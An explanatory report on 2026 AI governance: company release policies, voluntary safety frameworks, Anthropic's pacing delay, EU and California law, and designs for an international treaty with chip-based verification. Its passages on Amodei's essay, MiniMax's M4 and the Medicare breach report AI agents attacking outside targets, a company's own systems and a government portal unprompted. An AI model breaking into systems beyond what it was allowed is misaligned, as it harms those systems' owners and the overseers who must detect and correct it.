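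Some companies have begun to set their own limits. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test each model without its external filters, as someone who downloaded it would run it, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model under standard procedures if it is weaker than the best open-weight model in every area. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model in any area needs extra safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a margin of safety before publishing.

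Comparing a model with existing ones is sensible, because withholding it achieves little if people can already download a better one. But under this approach, each company's release makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the strongest models.

MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and will supply them only to a limited group of research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax said that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, and had attacked the company's own systems. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, but it excludes foreigners.

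### Does a limit only move the capability abroad?

American companies often argue that if the government restricts them, customers will use Chinese models instead. This was easy to imagine during the June shutdown, because anyone could download GLM-5.2, which RANE (2026) described as almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable overall than the strongest closed American models, and its judgement is more reliable because it rests on a range of tests. A defender who only needed to scan code might have found GLM-5.2 an adequate substitute, but it would have been a worse one for an attacker who wanted finished exploits.

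A limit on an American model therefore delays access to its capabilities by some months. If the gap stayed at Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, an open-weight model would match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about spring 2027. MiniMax's results suggest that an open-weight model could catch up sooner.

Access to chips probably strongly affects how long the delay lasts. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot has a reason to make the controls sound harmful, but its prediction fits what is known about how much computing power frontier models need.

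The argument that capability moves abroad is also hard to reconcile with the American agencies' view of distillation. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, restricting an American model slows them down too, because they need access to a model to distil it. Blocking their fraudulent accounts will make little difference if they can manage without copying.

Chip controls may delay Chinese models, but they may also have the unwelcome side effect of giving developers another reason to publish the weights. Webster points out that Chinese companies have trouble serving their users and training the next model with the same few chips. Publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own hardware.

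## AI companies' voluntary limits and the laws built on them

DeepSeek's release policy ties extra safeguards to a model's capabilities, an approach Western companies had been developing since 2023. Such promises are voluntary, and a company can rewrite one it finds too expensive, but the European Union and California now enforce some of them by law.

### From the White House pledges to the Seoul commitments

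In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration they would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, let outside experts take part in the testing, and guard unreleased weights against theft. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five others soon made similar promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The commitments did not specify what a company should do if a model did badly in the tests.

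Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish, by February 2025, thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. METR, an AI testing organisation, reviewed such policies later in 2025 and found that twelve companies had published one. Zhipu AI, a Chinese signatory now called Z.ai, was not among the twelve, and it faced no penalty.

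The latest promises date from 29 September 2026, when the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord recommends internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Several of the companies already did some of this. The recommendations cover how to organise safety work and are vaguer than the Seoul text about when to stop.

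The accord names no auditors and is not legally binding (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits and could gain from stricter requirements, but her concern is valid because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

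### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023, and most later ones work in a similar way. A company names a capability it considers dangerous, such as seriously helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the capability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must put specified protections in place before releasing the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, it must do so before continuing training.

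Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, though it had not confirmed this. It added filters for questions about weapons and tightened the security of the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its servers. A thief who could otherwise copy the weights in minutes would need much longer, which gives the company time to notice.

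The weakness of these voluntary limits is that the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its protections are good enough. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to release GPT-6 Astra despite the "Critical" rating for hacking because it judged its own safeguards sufficient. The 2025 version also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. InfoQ's Chinese edition reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a new framework covering the whole life of a frontier model.

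### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy had no such exception. The company promised to stop training if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, it replaced this promise with a much more conditional one, to consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

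Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that a unilateral commitment made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had also found the thresholds harder to apply than it expected, because it often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had crossed one.

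The difficulty with the tests is a good reason to rewrite a threshold. The argument about competitors may still be right, but a company could use it to get out of almost any expensive promise, and Anthropic knew it would have competitors when it made this one.

### A two-company example

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to delay their next model for safety work. If neither delays, each earns $10 billion (all figures here are invented). If only one delays, it loses customers and earns $6 billion, while its rival earns $14 billion. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other, but revenue arrives later and each earns $9 billion.

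Racing also makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would cost each company $10 billion, whichever of them caused it, because governments would restrict the whole industry. Each company's expected cost is the chance of an accident multiplied by $10 billion.

| | Profit before accidents | Chance of an accident | Expected cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $10bn each | 30% | $3bn each | **$7bn each** |
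| One delays | $6bn for the one that delays, $14bn for its rival | 20% | $2bn each | **$4bn and $12bn** |
| Both delay | $9bn each | 10% | $1bn each | **$8bn each** |

If its rival races, a company can expect $7 billion from racing and $4 billion from delaying. If its rival delays, it can expect $12 billion from racing and $8 billion from delaying. Racing pays better in both cases, so two sensible companies will both race and end up with $7 billion each. A law that made both delay would give them $8 billion each. A company can therefore refuse to limit itself alone and still sincerely support the same limit for every company.

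The result depends on the law covering every serious competitor. If a foreign company outside the law took $2 billion from each of the two companies while they waited, each would be left with $6 billion, which is worse than racing, and both would lobby against the law. The result also depends on how much profit a company loses by delaying alone. A company whose rival is racing would break even if delaying cost it $1 billion in profit instead of $4 billion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the cost is often lower than people assume, because recruits and sometimes customers prefer a company known for being careful, and competitors then copy it.

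### Amodei's measures of 30 November

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons: AI models were speeding up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. On 30 November he announced what Anthropic would do on its own.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No incident prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months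 apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next, and to give people time to study each model before Anthropic uses it this way.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is short because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and apply them when training starts in January. Amodei's claim can still be right, because he was comparing the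 delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a company may lose six weeks of a commercial lead while the technology as a whole hardly slows down.

The 14-day wait would have a greater effect if it remained in force throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized so short a wait. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once rapid self-improvement began, so the waits would total 84 days.

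Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's estimates for that wait are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work, generously assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. This roughly fits the two-company example, since Anthropic, acting alone, accepted a limit about a fifth as long as the one it wants for every company.

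The example also fits less well because Anthropic's investors did not act as if the delay would hurt the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the delay costing the company little, or with investors thinking that new laws might follow and protect its position.

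Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic waits 14 days. To address this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators from organisations such as METR, who get roughly the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see far more than a chemical weapons inspector who visits a plant every few years, but a company that invited them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

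### OpenAI's proposals

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed its own limits. Amodei wants to control how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards, and developers would have to show at each threshold that adequate safeguards were in place. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

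It did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and usually improves smoothly as models get better, so a company would get some warning before it reached a limit. But companies would have to use the same hidden text and divide it into pieces the same way for their scores to be comparable. Perplexity also misses much of what a model learns in later training, including a good deal of its skill at hacking, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

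OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this set it back against competitors. Both companies have therefore held back without a law requiring it, for periods they chose. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will agree on how to hold back together.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

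If the two companies in the example signed a contract to delay together, each could reach $8 billion without waiting for Congress. But the contract might be illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts are very suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

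The suspicion is reasonable. If racing carried no risk of an accident, but delaying together saved each company $3 billion in training costs, each would earn $12 billion instead of $10 billion, customers would wait longer for better models, and nobody would be any safer. A court would see much the same contract whether the delay reduced the risk of an accident or only raised profits.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether cooperation on safety between AI companies needs special protection or whether existing antitrust law can recognise genuine, narrowly drawn safety agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic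 was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption would help companies warn one another about an attack but would not cover an agreement to delay a model. A law that required the delay would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress and would have no agreement of their own to defend. It would also let elected officials decide how long the delay lasts.

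### The EU AI Act and SB 53

Two laws already turn parts of the voluntary promises into duties:

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
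| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Before 2026 a developer could ignore its own framework, but the state's attorney general can now sue one that does. Developers still write the frameworks themselves, and may weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law was in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

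The European law sets duties that a company cannot change. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them, and it calls for each developer to have a framework with risk levels and safeguards much like those promised in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. Developers who sign still decide at first which risks are acceptable, but the European Commission can demand information, test a model and require changes.

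For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's would be far smaller. In the two-company example, racing is worth $3 billion more than delaying when the rival also races, so neither fine would change the decision. The Commission has a stronger threat, since it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

No federal law overrides SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal those laws. The White House (2026) has since asked Congress, in a national policy framework, to override many state rules, but the framework was still a proposal in July 2026. New York's version of SB 53 takes effect in January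 2027.

### What companies say and what they lobby for

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Six weeks later, Amodei published his own principles for legislation, which were stricter than the draft on each of these points:

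| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| When the government may block a model | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

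Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". A confidential draft is often an opening offer, and a company might reasonably ask for less than it wants to get a bill passed. But a company that wants stricter rules normally has to push a legislature towards them, because other companies will push the other way. A weak opening offer from the company that talks most about danger makes a weak law more likely. The revised bill will be better evidence of Anthropic's position than either document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei's views on state laws and on keeping companies liable for the harm they cause.

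Anthropic has some record of supporting limits on itself. It endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it, and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation. OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a safety law in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the November proposal to limit superintelligence. He has also been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI laws.

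Some of this is compatible with sincere concern. In the two-company example, a developer gains from a rule that covers all its competitors, and a national law does that better than a state one. But SB 53 applies to any large developer that does business in California, which includes all the leading American companies, so wanting a rule that covers their competitors gives them little reason to oppose it.

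### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. It also reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the late disclosure and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

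Albanese considered the direct effects minor. His objection, in Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, was to the delay. Australia ran the portal, but OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done. For about three months, a foreign company decided when a government would find out that someone had broken into its computers. (Part of the delay may have been in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays there too.)

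Neither law would have helped Australia much. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in at a statistics portal would probably not count. If it did, the report would go to California's emergency services office, which keeps such reports confidential. The European code of practice allows only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to the Commission's AI Office, which has no duty to tell the Australian government.

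Ordinary data breach laws did not fit the case either, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a theft, which it cannot do if it has not noticed. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Publishing them was better than hiding them, but without a reporting deadline and an outside check of the company's records, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether there were more.

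Australia could require any AI company that sells services there to tell the government within days when one of its agents breaks into an Australian system. OpenAI has Australian customers to lose, so it would probably comply. The rule would be much harder to enforce against a developer with no business in the country, and it would not help if the agent ran on an open-weight model, because the developer would have no records of the agent's activity.

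## Proposals for an international agreement on AI

After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman. Under international law, Australia could have made a claim only against the United States, and the claim would probably have failed because a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do, even those based on its territory. A treaty on AI could change that, and researchers and politicians have proposed several designs. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks, warn each other about serious incidents, set "minimum guardrails" and keep humans involved in major military operations. No treaty yet limited what AI companies could build.

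### When a state answers for a company

The standard statement of the rules on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a company's conduct is attributed to the state, meaning it counts as the state's own, if the law has given the company governmental powers and the company was using them at the time, as a firm that runs a prison might. Conduct is also attributed to the state if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

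A government's control over an outside group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court held that the United States was not responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government does not become responsible for everything an AI company's models do by investing in the company or buying its products.

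A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards by adopting it as its own. The court found no proof that the militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 had been acting for Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the court held that this made the occupation an act of the state. A minister's praise for a company's cyberattack would probably not be enough on its own to make the state responsible.

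The American cyber strategy of March 2026, which promises companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, may test these rules. The United States is responsible if officials choose a target and tell a company to attack it, but its responsibility is much less clear if the company chooses its own target in the hope of a reward.

A state may be at fault for failing to prevent a company's act even when the act is not attributed to the state. This duty of prevention, called due diligence, requires the state to make a reasonable effort but not to succeed. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for mines that had damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than forty sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

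The best-known case about a company concerns a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it set detailed limits on how the smelter could operate. The tribunal had no power over the company, so Canada had to make the company comply. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and everyone knew where the fumes came from.

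Australia would have had neither advantage. Nothing public suggests that American officials told OpenAI's agent to enter the Medicare portal or approved of it later, so Australia would have had to argue that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence. That would have meant showing that officials knew, or should have known, that such agents were likely to break into foreign systems, and did too little about it. This would have been difficult in June, but it would be easier after another break-in because OpenAI has since disclosed other cases of its agents misbehaving.

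Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it is, while Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support such a rule. A treaty could settle the question for AI by listing what a company's home state must do.

### How a treaty can miss the company

If the United States signed a treaty requiring inspections of the largest AI training runs, OpenAI would probably have no new duties until Congress passed a law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued the main rules for companies only in December 1999. An AI company could release several generations of models during a delay that long.

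A company's home state may also stay out of the treaty. Without China, an agreement would put no duties on DeepSeek or Moonshot, and without the United States it would not cover most of the leading closed models. A company could create a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and rent chips there. A home state can regulate what its companies do abroad, but its legislature has to choose to.

Military exemptions could leave another gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. If a treaty exempted military work, a company that sold the same model to banks and to the Pentagon might claim that the exemption covered the model's training.

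If a company broke the rules, other governments could complain to its home state but would usually have no claim against the company itself.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with power to inspect the most advanced projects. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an AI agency a few weeks later. Under this design, states would join the agency and pass laws requiring their companies to admit its inspectors, but the companies would have no vote in the agency.

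In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) writes that governments have "no appetite" for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021 and later worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members requested a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on AI using existing resources, but did not mention an agency.

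Chesterman also doubts that the UN and similar organisations can deal with an industry they exclude. He writes that they are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and often "vehemently opposed" to it. In 2024 the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI encouraged the private sector "to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws", which companies already had to do.

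This objection applies more to how such bodies write rules than to how they enforce them. The IAEA has no company members either, but its inspectors still visit Cameco's uranium plant in Ontario. But governments that write technical rules without much advice from industry can get them wrong, as the Wassenaar members did with intrusion software.

An AI agency would also need something to offer countries. When President Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency in 1953, he wanted to spread peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up trying to build a bomb. Many poorer countries would welcome a similar bargain for AI because, according to Chesterman, they worry more about being left behind than about misuse. But companies own most of the models and computing power that the agency would offer, so governments would have to buy access or compel the companies to provide it.

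Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, eight years after Hiroshima. Chesterman points out that there is no comparable evidence of the harm AI could do. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed governments but did far less damage than the bomb.

### A US-China agreement with national licences

A smaller agreement, between only the United States and China, might be easier to reach. The two governments could agree on a limit, and each could enforce it by licensing its own companies. American and Chinese companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the agreement could cover most of it without creating a new organisation.

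Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller ones and track AI chips. The limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's AI safety law. The ban would stop frontier development, and leading AI companies would almost certainly oppose it.

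Requiring a licence for training runs above a higher limit would be less drastic, but American officials have no clear legal power to do so. Even the June order against Anthropic, which concerned foreign access to finished models, had a weak legal basis. Congress would need to pass a licensing law, and companies could challenge refusals in court. China's government could act much faster. American negotiators might wonder whether it would apply its licences as strictly to a favoured company, and Chinese negotiators whether an American judge would overturn the arrangement.

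Each government would also be inspecting companies that it wanted to beat foreign rivals. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A regulator that believes this has a reason to be lenient, so each country would want a way to check the other's licences.

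### Companies at the table

Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman set out a third design in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. They proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, a forum in which the major AI powers would try to prevent an arms race, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond when AI threatened to cause a crisis. They wanted AI companies to take part in governance because companies control the technology and understand it best.

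The chemical industry's experience supports giving companies a role in writing the rules. The objection is that it invites capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Chesterman describes the problem as a mismatch: users have an interest in limiting AI companies but no leverage, while the companies have leverage but no interest in limits that reduce their profits. A seat would give them more leverage still. It would also favour companies large enough to send experts to every meeting. (Suleyman was running an AI company when he and Bremmer made the proposal.)

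The proposed board is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies. Banks advise it but are not members.

The International Labour Organization gives private groups a vote. Each country sends four delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. All four can vote on the text of a labour treaty, though only states can ratify it. Employers' votes are less dangerous there because workers have the same number. An AI body that gave companies a vote would need a similar counterweight, and it is not clear who could provide it. Users are not organised as workers are. Independent researchers could partly fill this role, but many of them depend on AI companies for funding or access.

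Companies can also have influence without a formal seat. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, attended the summits between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May and Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American limits on sales of Nvidia's chips were among the main disagreements between the two countries. A formal seat would at least make a company's role public and let other groups ask for a seat too.

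### Confidence-building measures

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want to do with it. They suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone may have. The United States and the Soviet Union used many of these. From 1988, for example, each promised the other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack, but they did not limit the number of launches.

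Governments could announce large AI training runs, compare their methods of testing models and report accidents. They could start without agreeing on a definition of a dangerous model or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Companies would also have less reason to object, because they would lose no sales and reveal less. But a government could keep every promise while its companies built something extremely dangerous.

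### One rule under four designs

The differences are easier to see with a sample rule that bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless there is an inspection. An American company might want to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40 per cent of that in practice, each chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The run would take about 58 days on 100,000 chips.

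| Design | Who declares the run | Who inspects | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic-style agency | The company tells an American regulator, which tells the agency | The agency's staff | The United States, under pressure from other members |
| US-China licences | The company applies to an American regulator, which tells China | American officials, with some means for China to check | The regulator, by refusing a licence |
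| Bodies with companies at the table | The company tells its government and the joint body | Experts whom governments and companies have agreed on | The United States, perhaps on the body's advice |
| Confidence-building measures | The United States tells China | Nobody | Nobody, unless American law already allows it |

Bremmer and Suleyman did not work out a rule like this, so the third row is only one way their design might operate.

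In every row of the table, the information originates with the company, and only the company's own government can stop the training run. For example, an international agency could embarrass the United States by publishing a critical report, but it could not shut down a data centre in Texas.

The rule also does not define what an inspector has to find. Before training, inspectors can check who has access to the chips, how well the company will protect the weights and which tests it has planned, but they cannot yet test the model itself. A useful agreement would therefore need to require further inspections during training and specify which results should stop the run.

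### What chip-based checks can show

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that both sides can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike. The 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model is dangerous. But inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing they have done, which is the main attraction of a rule based on computation.

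In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described how such a check might work:

1. Chip makers report their sales, so that inspectors know who owns each advanced chip.
2. While a chip is training a model, its built-in software occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
3. The company keeps a record of the data and settings it used.
4. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read the fingerprints.
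5. They repeat short parts of the training to see whether the company's record would really have produced those weights.

Random checks would work well against large violations. If a company secretly used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 50 chips would have a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. If it used only 1,000, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, but a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on that many chips would take about sixteen years.

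Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. A secret site with 100,000 chips would draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellites and electricity records might reveal it. Several smaller sites would be harder to spot, though connecting them for a single training run is difficult.

Most chips already in use do not keep such records, and companies could refuse an update that added the feature. China would also have to build it into its own chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind", but he also says Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 as they try to develop their own supply. A check built into American chips will show less as Chinese companies use fewer of them.

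Repeating part of the training would expose the weights and data, the company's most valuable secrets, to inspectors. The company could let inspectors repeat the training on its own premises, on machines with no outside connection, but both sides would still have to trust those machines.

### Where the rule stops binding

A country outside the agreement could invite companies to train there. Members could best respond by refusing to sell that country chips, which would work as long as the main chip-making countries were members. Fujimoto and Benz also mention a much harsher idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Most of the data centres at risk would belong to private companies, some of which would have customers in the attacking countries.

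The rule would not stop anyone from running models whose weights are already public, and a company could train one of these models further with much less computation than the original training took. If the rule counted only the new training, the company could produce a more dangerous model without an inspection. If it also counted the original training, it would cover every small business that adapted a large open-weight model.

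More efficient training would weaken the rule even if everyone obeyed it. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and would escape inspection. Governments could lower the limit regularly, but each time they would have to inspect more companies and smaller data centres. A treaty that required every member to ratify each change would soon be out of date, so a technical committee would need the power to adjust the limit.

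### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the scientific body that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted. It summarises evidence each year but does not tell governments what to do. Its members serve as individuals, so a company's employee may sit on it but does not represent the company, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

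The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Companies, universities and campaign groups can take part, whereas a single state can keep a company out of the UN's cyber talks. It is easier for governments to let companies in here because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules. Both exclude military uses of AI.

### The American and Chinese talks

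The Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, but they produced little. The second Trump administration took longer to begin talks. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much to expect from the new consultation channels announced at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the dialogue out of fear of losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

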